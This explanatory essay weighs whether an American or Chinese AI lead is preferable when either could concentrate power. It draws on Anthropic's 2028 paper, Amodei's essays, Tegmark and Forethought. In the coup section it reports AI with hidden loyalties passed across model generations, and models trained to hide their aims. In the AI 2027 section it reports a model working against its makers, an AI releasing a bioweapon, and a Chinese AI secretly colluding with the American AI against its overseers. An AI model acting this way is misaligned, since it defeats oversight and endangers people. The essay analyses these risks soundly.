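# Which country should win the AI race if either winner would concentrate power?

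## What the question asks and what "winning" would mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials commonly describe them as racing each other. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People who talk this way usually assume that, if one country is to control the most powerful AI, it should be the United States. Others doubt that the answer is clear, because either government, or a small group inside it, might use the technology to take power that nobody could take back.

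In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) questioned whether an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. He posted it that April on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the United States government, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As a citizen of neither country, he asked what his life would be like under an AI that served either state, and whether anybody had written down the reasons for expecting the American one to be better. It was not obvious to him which side to cheer for, though he did not claim that the two were equal. He assumed for the sake of argument that a great power's AGI would serve its national interest at all, which he thought doubtful.

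The answer depends a good deal on that concession and on what "winning" means. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to bring "complete world domination". A country with such a lead could impose its will on everyone else. Mateusz, who quotes Bostrom's definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing seldom use the phrase but mean much the same when they write about robust military superiority.

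Concentration of power means that a few people gain control that courts, voters, rivals or subordinates can no longer check. It can happen in a country that has no advantage over others, and a country could in principle dominate the world while its own courts and elections kept working. Lock-in means that an arrangement of power or values becomes practically impossible to reverse. The choice of winner matters so much because lock-in is possible, since people can outlast a bad government if its power can still be reversed.

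### When the choice of winner matters

Which country wins matters only if three things are true. People must be able to control the AI. The lead must be decisive, or at least last long enough to shape what comes after. And the leading country's government or firms must be the ones who decide how people use the AI.

If an AI acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, the values of the country that built it no longer matter. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* who strongly favoured the United States conceded that if nobody can align such a system, it makes no difference which country builds the thing that kills everyone. But a person could still favour whichever country is less likely to lose control in the first place, regardless of its values.

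If leads are short and have no lasting effect, nobody wins in a sense that matters. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay from before GPT-5, gives the example of electricity, which made Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between nations, and which all developed countries now have. The essay describes the same pattern in cars and computers. It treats the atomic bomb as an exception because a country either has one or does not, whereas a country without stealth bombers just has slightly worse aircraft. On that view, an AI model two years behind the best is worse but still usable.

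The condition about who decides can fail in two ways. First, control can spread beyond the country that invented the technology. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, gives the example of the internet, which American engineers built on libertarian principles and the Chinese party-state turned into an instrument of surveillance and censorship. Open-weight models make this easier, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Second, control can narrow to one group within the winning country. One reply to Tomás B. held that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its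 own country, despite any checks and balances. An ordinary citizen of that country would then be in much the same position as a foreigner.

Even with all three conditions in place, the choice matters only as far as the two winners would behave differently. An Astral Codex Ten essay doubts that they would differ much, because a leap of that size would create so much wealth that a ruler could share it while giving up almost nothing, and anyone short of a sadist could let people live as they pleased. The essay admits that this argument depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist. It also seems to assume that rulers mainly want what wealth can buy, but some have wanted obedience or belief, which abundance does not supply.

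None of this yet says what a government ought to do. Mateusz separates four claims that the American case for racing usually runs together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to get that advantage first.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying for it is the best American bet even after rivals react.

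Only the claim that American primacy would be good bears directly on Tomás B.'s question. Someone could accept that claim and still think racing is a mistake, because China could respond with its own crash programme or, in the extreme case, a pre-emptive strike.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

Much of the case against decisive leads rests on how quickly others catch up. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, makes this argument in his 2025 annual letter, which the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes. He says Chinese laboratories are not years behind, so they would probably follow closely if an American laboratory built a superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Drexel makes the same comparison and notes that American nuclear dominance lasted four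 years.

The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent for both sides, though. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute observes that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first, but that getting it second mattered much less in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted only four years, but even that could have mattered a lot if the United States had exploited its advantage.

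Mateusz adds that being much stronger than an opponent is not the same as being able to dictate to it. The United States failed to get the outcomes it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The gap in power is even wider between industrial nations and the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, yet no outsider has managed to establish contact there. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because outsiders have had little to gain from forcing contact. His argument is also about imposing one's will without causing unacceptable moral harm, and governments differ in how much harm they will accept. It is therefore less reassuring about a brutal winner, the kind people have more reason to fear, than about a scrupulous one.

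Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and as long as each could still retaliate after an attack, better software alone would not let either give the other orders. Believers in decisive advantage reply that a superintelligence might find ways to cripple an enemy's command and control by cyberattack, an argument Wang reports without accepting. If that worked, deterrence would fail, but a government that saw it coming would have a motive to strike first. If it failed, the two countries would have raced into something like the Cold War stand-off, which is the outcome Mateusz thinks critics of the race have neglected.

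The main reply is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose an American laboratory builds a system that makes its own research ten times faster, and a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months the American laboratory does what would once have been seventy months of work. The Chinese laboratory then speeds up too, so it stays seven months behind, but that lag now represents nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Nobody knows whether the factor would be ten or whether it would hold, but the example shows how a short lead in time could become a large lead in power. The leader would still have to turn that power into a permanent advantage before the follower reached the same point.

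Chinese laboratories' record of following closely is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these laboratories, now six or seven months behind, would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not draw on that progress. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy older training data cheaply, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. A laboratory that kept its best system in-house to speed up its own research would cut off much of that supply.

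Astral Codex Ten turned the reply about self-accelerating research into a dilemma. A race has a finish line only if AI improves itself very fast, but then people are least likely to keep control, because they have no time to correct one version before the next replaces it. If AI improves slowly, there may be time to keep control, but winning matters little. This is a good argument against people who dismiss both dangers at once. It is weaker as a proof that winning never matters, because the essay contrasts ordinary progress with an overnight transformation and omits the cases in between. For example, a tenfold acceleration over seven months would open a very large gap between competitors and leave some time for testing, though far less than the new capabilities would require.

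People disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. Drexel reports growing scepticism even among researchers who are bullish about AI, and Astral Codex Ten thought a shortage of computing power would hold it back. Neither point rules it out. A decisive lead therefore seems possible, but nobody can guarantee one, so a policy that depends on one is a gamble.

### How large the lead is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Release dates probably understate the lead somewhat, because American firms often keep their best models in-house for months. The ChinaTalk article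 would add two months for this. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took hold.

By other accounts, the gap has almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised by Business Today (2026), called it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. When the Chinese firm Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. However, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest leading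 models on cyber tasks.

A gap in test scores is a different measure from a lag in months, and both depend heavily on which tests are used. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 percent against 78 on an unpublished programming test. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of about two months instead of eight. The estimates of seven to nine months rest on broader sets of tests, some of them private, so they deserve more trust than a difference in one score.

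### Months of lead

With a gap of this size, hardly anyone ever faces a choice between AI in America and AI in China. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald wrote that a somewhat more accurate choice is between AGI in the United States with China following six to twelve months later, and AGI in the United States with China following three to six months later. An export rule or a delayed release changes the length of that gap, but not which country is first.

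Advocates of a lead are vague about what an extra month of it is worth. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and got no clear answer. She concluded from policy that the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. That can't be right without qualification, because a month gained by skipping safety tests has a downside, and so does a month that lengthens the time in which a few people hold a power nobody else has.

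A month of American delay does not necessarily bring China a month closer. According to ChinaTalk, if American laboratories held finished models back for six more months, their Chinese followers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or research methods would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. The author acknowledges that these are estimates, but they suggest that someone who firmly wants the United States to stay ahead need not oppose every slowdown.

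Tomás B.'s remark that he saw no obvious side to cheer for could reflect several attitudes. Someone who prefers an American lead judges it better overall than a Chinese one, perhaps only slightly or tentatively, and may still consider both bad. Someone who is indifferent judges the two outcomes exactly equal, so any small improvement to one, such as a slightly stronger guarantee for foreigners, would decide the choice. Someone who is ambivalent has reasons on both sides that do not determine a ranking, so the same improvement might not decide it. Philosophers have built a formal test on this difference.

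## Anthropic's argument for a lead held by democracies

Tomás B. asked whether anyone had written down the reasons for expecting an American AI to be better than a Chinese one. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the closest any AI developer has come to an answer. Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the CCP in AI, if possible by one to two years.

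The argument is older than the paper. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian rulers could use it to conquer the world and control everyone at home. He also gave a safety reason for a lead, which does not depend on who would rule better. If democratic and authoritarian countries approach superintelligence side by side, each will drop its precautions for fear of the other, so democracies need a "healthy lead" as a margin for error.

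That October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called his version of the strategy an "entente". *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critique of the strategy by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep those chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries would be better off joining. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

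### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic bases its argument on two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. All the leading laboratories are American, and most of the world economy runs on their systems, while Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies. The United States uses its advantage to deter aggression and to win Beijing's cooperation on AI safety and trade. Other countries join the stronger side, and their support strengthens it further.

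In the second version, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and army, and its military hackers get further into the infrastructure of most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, adequate models across much of the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there.

In the second scenario, the United States is still a few months ahead, much as it is now, although Anthropic's introduction mentions China overtaking it. The paper therefore compares a long American lead with a short one rather than with a Chinese lead. It also leaves out the possibilities that an American president or company might abuse a long lead, that a long lead might end in an AI nobody controls, or that the two governments might agree on limits. Without those cases, the paper can only show that a long lead is better if the leader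 behaves well.

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to foreign data centres and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal. It also wants the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI abroad.

### Whether building first sets the rules

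Anthropic starts from the claim that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it. China's use of the internet, an American invention, is evidence against a simple version of this claim. Anthropic's more careful version divides the competition into four fronts: how capable the models are, how fast each country adopts them, whose systems the rest of the world uses, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important, but thinks China could trail in capability and still gain the advantage through fast adoption and cheap exports.

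The best evidence for the value of being first is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to want first access, but the advantage lasts only until others build something similar, and the example does not show that the first builder's rules would last.

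### Why the CCP in particular

Anthropic singles out the Chinese Communist Party because the party has both the means and the motive. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled AI labs near the frontier. The party runs the world's largest authoritarian state and already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and police minorities, most extensively in Xinjiang. More powerful AI could end its dependence on human enforcers. The Chinese army also buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

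Few other governments come close to that combination, and most dictatorships have no comparable laboratories. But an American lead would protect other countries from the CCP more than it would protect the Chinese, who have the most to fear from the party. AI can be good enough for repression without being the best in the world. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the 2028 models a year or two later, so a Chinese dissident gains at most that much time unless democracies use it to change how the Chinese government behaves.

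In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei writes that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. This would be a much more aggressive use of a lead than deterrence, and Beijing would have more reason to resist it.

### What chip controls could achieve

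The forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is based on computing power. More chips allow laboratories to train larger models, serve more customers and run more of the experiments that yield better training methods. Anthropic therefore doubts that Chinese ingenuity can make up for a shortage of chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China also lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites a separate study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

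Chinese models are only months behind despite the controls. Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories have talented staff and get around the restrictions. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. American law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

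Anthropic does not explain how it converts a number of chips into a number of months, but a rough calculation makes its range believable. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fourfold each year. A laboratory with an eleventh of the leader's compute would then need about 21 months to reach the leader's present level, provided its own supply grew just as fast. The laboratory could catch up sooner if the Chinese government pooled the country's chips, or if it kept learning from American models. ChinaTalk's estimate of thirteen or fourteen months without help from American progress points to the lower end of Anthropic's range. A lead of about a year therefore looks attainable. A two-year lead would require very good enforcement, much of it outside the United States.

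Critics say the controls push China to develop its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on one years before the controls began and still cannot compete. That earlier spending shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they may have strengthened it, and China's progress could still speed up.

Anthropic would gain commercially from all of its proposals. Chip controls hold back its competitors, rules against distillation make its models harder to copy, and export promotion enlarges its market. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir. These interests do not refute the argument, because they have no bearing on whether China can make enough chips. Nvidia also has the opposite interest,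 since it could sell more chips without the controls. But Anthropic's interests are a reason to want outside evidence for claims that rest on its own word, such as how much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation.

### If nobody can control the winner's AI

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe. Companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead over China would ease that pressure, but American companies would still be racing one another. Amodei accepts this in his January essay and wants a common legal framework to deal with it, but none of the three policies in the May paper would create one.

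Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argues that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners.

He proposes that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, but could not deploy AGI without first giving a quantitative guarantee that it is safe. The United States and China would then share an interest in making everyone else follow the same rules. One commenter complained that this amounts to saying "build AI safely" without explaining how. That is a fair criticism of the term, but requiring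 companies to prove safety before release would still change what they do.

The usual reply to Tegmark is that a larger lead gives more time for safety. Amodei proposes denying chips to autocracies to slow them down by a few years, which could give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He thinks stopping altogether is impossible, because authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could enforce an agreement. Chip controls fit this reply better than the "scaling quickly" in his 2024 essay, because they slow the follower without speeding up the leader.

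But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American laboratories are still making leaps as large as Mythos Preview and their lead is still growing, which suggests they have not slowed down much. The lead also has to be long enough. If researchers need one more year to learn how to control these systems, a two-year lead could save everyone. Tegmark says AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, and if the control problem takes that long to solve, a two-year lead will not be enough.

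A long lead could also be dangerous because China might strike first if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons kept the Soviet Union safe even if it fell far behind. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. These arguments apply most strongly to the long lead that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic believes a large American advantage would make safety talks with China more productive, but if China feared for its deterrent, it might see those talks as a way to keep it in second place.

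Some of this disagreement comes down to which disaster people expect. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* expressed it as a simple product:

P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Suppose two people agree that the first factor is 60 percent. One thinks people will probably keep control and puts the second factor at 90 percent, which makes the overall risk of lasting authoritarianism 54 percent. The other puts the second factor at 20 percent, which makes the risk 12 percent. They have the same opinion of dictators, but the second person worries far more about the 80 percent chance that nobody will be in control. Tegmark's answer to the first person is that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy when both countries could stay with tool AI and nuclear deterrence.

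Another commenter asked Tegmark what he would do if China clearly refused to cooperate and raced ahead with worse safety plans. The commenter thought the United States could then either try to reach AGI first or hope that China changed course. This is the hardest case for Tegmark's proposal, because American safety standards would not bind a Chinese laboratory. In that case, denying China chips would make sense even to someone who wanted no American AGI.

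### Amodei's own list of dangers

Amodei's essays discuss the danger from the leading side much more fully than the May paper does. In January he listed those he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power, "in order of severity". He put the CCP first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admitted that it was awkward to include AI companies as the head of one.

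Amodei ranks democracies above most dictatorships in his list of threats. His criteria are access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression, so a strong country can rank high even if its government is fairly good. Most dictatorships rank lower because they do not build frontier models. The ranking does not directly answer which country would make the best winner, but it does show that he takes abuse by a democracy seriously. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

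He proposes that democracies use AI for defence except where doing so would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. Existing law may not be enough to prevent mass surveillance. In his example, the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution, and AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because democracies may need them for defence. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

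In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed ways to address these worries. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and might give judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used abroad. He would stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action the right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. He would also require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. These rules would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors.

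He makes similar safeguards a condition of membership in his coalition of democracies. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and they would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. This is a better standard than nationality because it depends on what a government does with AI.

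Amodei does not explain who would enforce it against the strongest member. He says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The allies would have some leverage, since the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC are essential to making advanced chips. But they would depend on the United States for the best models, and probably for much of their defence. It is much harder to imagine the coalition expelling the United States for spying on its citizens than expelling a small member for doing the same.

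The May paper also omits Amodei's January warning that governments with weak legal protections could seize large data centres on their territory. Yet Anthropic's third policy promotes American AI hardware around the world.

### From democracies to one government

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead, but its policies would benefit the United States in particular. In its favourable scenario, every leading laboratory is in that country. The general argument for democracies supports an American lead only if the American government stays accountable while it holds the power a lead would bring, and if somebody can also hold the companies to account.

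The May paper does little to support either assumption. Anthropic writes that democratic values will shape the leading models and that those models will make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. It does not explain what would stop an American government from using the models to violate Americans' rights. Anthropic lists political stability as one of the four fronts of the competition but does not discuss it further.

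A writer in Current Affairs attacked this step after the January essay. The writer argued that Amodei explains how terrible a power AI could be, then helps give it to the American military under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. The article is a polemic and leaves out the limits Amodei proposes. But it is right that preferring democracy in general does not settle how far to trust a particular government.

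AI companies are a separate problem because nobody elected their leaders. Amodei said on a podcast that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In June he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check and said the industry should find stronger ones.

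Defenders of an American lead can reasonably reply that the alternative is a one-party state and that American voters can still remove a bad government. The United States will hold a presidential election in 2028, so a lead secured by then would soon pass to the winner. Nobody knows who that will be, so it makes more sense to limit power by law than to rely on the character of the people in office.

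Denying chips to China does not require giving the American government new powers over its own citizens, so a person could support the export controls and oppose domestic surveillance. The two issues are still connected, because the longer the American lead, the less any foreign power could do to help Americans against their own government. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Citizens without such systems would be just as badly matched against a government that had them.

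## How a national lead could become control by a few people

Americans as a whole control an American lead in AI only if people other than the president and a few executives keep some say over how it is used. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how they might lose that say. It concludes that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

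Its argument starts from the fact that nobody governs alone. Even dictators need enough soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to turn up, and all of them can refuse. This check often fails. Soldiers or other elites seized power by force more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010. It has worked much better in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter has little hope of recruiting them.

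AI that could do these people's jobs would remove the check, because a plotter would no longer need to recruit anyone. After the coup, the new ruler could also replace any supporters who had helped, whereas an ordinary dictator has to keep them content. Forethought thinks such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely. If the coup took place in the country that led in AI, the ruler might go on to control the rest of the world.

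All of this requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. It would have to surpass top human experts at strategy, cyberattack and weapons design, and control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That estimate assumes the systems would need no more computation than a human brain, which is far from certain.

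### Loyalty and access

Forethought calls an AI system loyal to a leader if its training makes it put that person's orders first. In one of its examples, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders want obedient staff for ordinary reasons and it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse someone with real authority.

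Heads of government and senior military officers are best placed to get AI systems that are openly loyal to them, though executives could also get such systems inside their own companies. A race with China makes the problem worse, because fear of falling behind makes it easy to justify deploying military AI before anyone has decided whom it should obey.

Executives are also the people most likely to create AI that has a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its buyer but works for somebody else. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could have it build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next until the government and the army were using AI that had it. An official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might try this too. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but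 Forethought concedes that in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to detect. Inserting it also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The danger grows once AI does that work, because there would be no colleagues to notice it.

A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems might not need any AI inside the army to take control. If everybody had these systems, people could use them to keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow, often for legitimate reasons. Rising costs drive out smaller companies, and a government might merge the rest to keep their models away from terrorists and rival states. Security rules would then keep ordinary employees from using the most dangerous capabilities, but executives and senior officials could demand exemptions.

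*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that accelerating progress would widen the gap between companies, as it would between countries, even if all of them were on the same growth path. Suppose that what a company can do with AI doubles every seven months. A company seven months ahead can then do twice as much as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same seven-month lead lets it do 128 times as much.

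A company could also gain power over a state without setting out to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, describes governments becoming dependent on a company's systems for critical strategic operations, which would give the company power over them. Amodei cites the East India Company as a precedent for a business taking on some of the character of a state.

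### The same danger under two governments

Forethought says its account of coups applies to both democracies and autocracies, but its examples mostly involve presidents and legislatures. Applying it to China therefore requires some inference.

Power in China is already concentrated in the Communist Party, which directs the government, the army and the courts, and which voters cannot remove. But the party still depends on police, censors and officials, and even surveillance as heavy as that in Xinjiang requires people to act on the results. Its leader also depends on generals and senior colleagues who could, in principle, combine against him. AI that replaced the police and officials would entrench the party against the public, and if it obeyed only the leader, it would entrench him against the party as well. Weakening the party's check on its leader would be a loss even in a dictatorship,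 because pressure from within the elite is one of the few ways a one-party state changes course.

The United States has more checks on power to lose. Courts, Congress and elections limit the president, while regulators and competitors limit company executives. But most of these checks work only if other people act on them, as officials and soldiers do when a court rules against the president. If AI systems that put the president first did those people's jobs, court orders could go unenforced without any change to the constitution. In either country, power could also concentrate more slowly if the government drew most of its revenue from AI companies. It would then depend less on its citizens' taxes, and Forethought compares this to oil-rich states that become less accountable. The American government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 has already raised the question of how well the existing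 checks work.

The people most likely to attempt a takeover also differ between the two countries. Private companies run the leading American projects, so both their executives and the president are a danger. The Chinese Communist Party probably controls Chinese companies more tightly than the US government controls American ones, so the party's leader is the main concern. But if the party put all its best researchers into one national project, it would have to trust whoever ran that project not to build a hidden loyalty into the AI.

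The case for an American lead therefore depends on whether the checks will hold. If they fail, a lead by either country would leave power with a few people whom nobody can remove, and the American constitution would no longer be a reason to prefer one group to the other. A person could still favour the United States because some chance of accountable government is better than very little. This argument doesn't assume that American leaders are better people than Chinese ones, but it is much stronger for someone who thinks the checks have a 90 percent chance of surviving than for someone who thinks they have a 20 percent chance.

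### From a lead to a committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American lead puts a small group in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues wrote it as a forecast, not a recommendation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to keep using the model.

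AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI eventually releases a bioweapon that kills everyone, so it makes no difference which country was ahead. In the more hopeful "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers find a way to build AI that does what its controllers want.

Slowing down uses up the American lead. To rebuild it, the president uses emergency powers over industry to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The other companies' executives get a place in the new structure in return for cooperating. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now control the strongest AI in the world. They gained this control without a coup, because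 the government merged the companies to stay ahead of China and so removed the competitors who might have kept OpenBrain in check.

Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world, but a few have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. It is also hard to hide a secret loyalty in the AI at this stage, because researchers can read its reasoning in plain English. The committee then requires its full approval for any change to the AI's guiding principles and lets every member see what the others ask the AI. These rules restore some of the old human check, but at most twenty people take part in it.

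Even the 2028 presidential election is fair only because the committee allows it to be. Its members argue over who may use an AI that would be the world's best campaign adviser, and agree to give both parties equal access. Some of them act on principle, but they also fear that somebody would tell the press if access were unequal. The opposition candidate says Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and goes on to win the election.

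The Chinese Communist Party loses power. China's AI, which has never shared the party's goals, secretly bargains with the American AI and betrays the party. In 2030 the Chinese AI sabotages the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control.

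The scenario leaves open who finally rules. Committee members who believe in democracy might alert Congress, and if the committee were split, no faction could turn all the AI against Congress. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public. Other members might keep power out of ambition, or because they feared that an honest investigation would expose old crimes. The scenario suggests that the committee would probably have settled this in 2028 without outsiders noticing. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The scenario is a little more hopeful, although the public has no reliable way to bring about the better outcome.

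*AI 2027* is a story, so it cannot show how likely any of this is. AI Futures Project, the group behind it, has since doubted that one company would lead by so much. In the group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. Competition like that would make it harder for one executive to take control, but it would not prevent a government from merging the companies. In *AI 2027*, such a merger leaves the committee without American rivals.

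### Safeguards in each country

Forethought recommends training AI to put the law above any person. Some American companies have started to write rules of this kind. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the "constitution" in which Anthropic tells its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override.

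These rules bind the model, but the company can still rewrite them. A critic in Lawfare objects that a real constitution protects people by limiting those who rule them, and that Anthropic's does not try to do this. Forethought suggests also putting such rules into government contracts, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, though it could still look for a more willing supplier.

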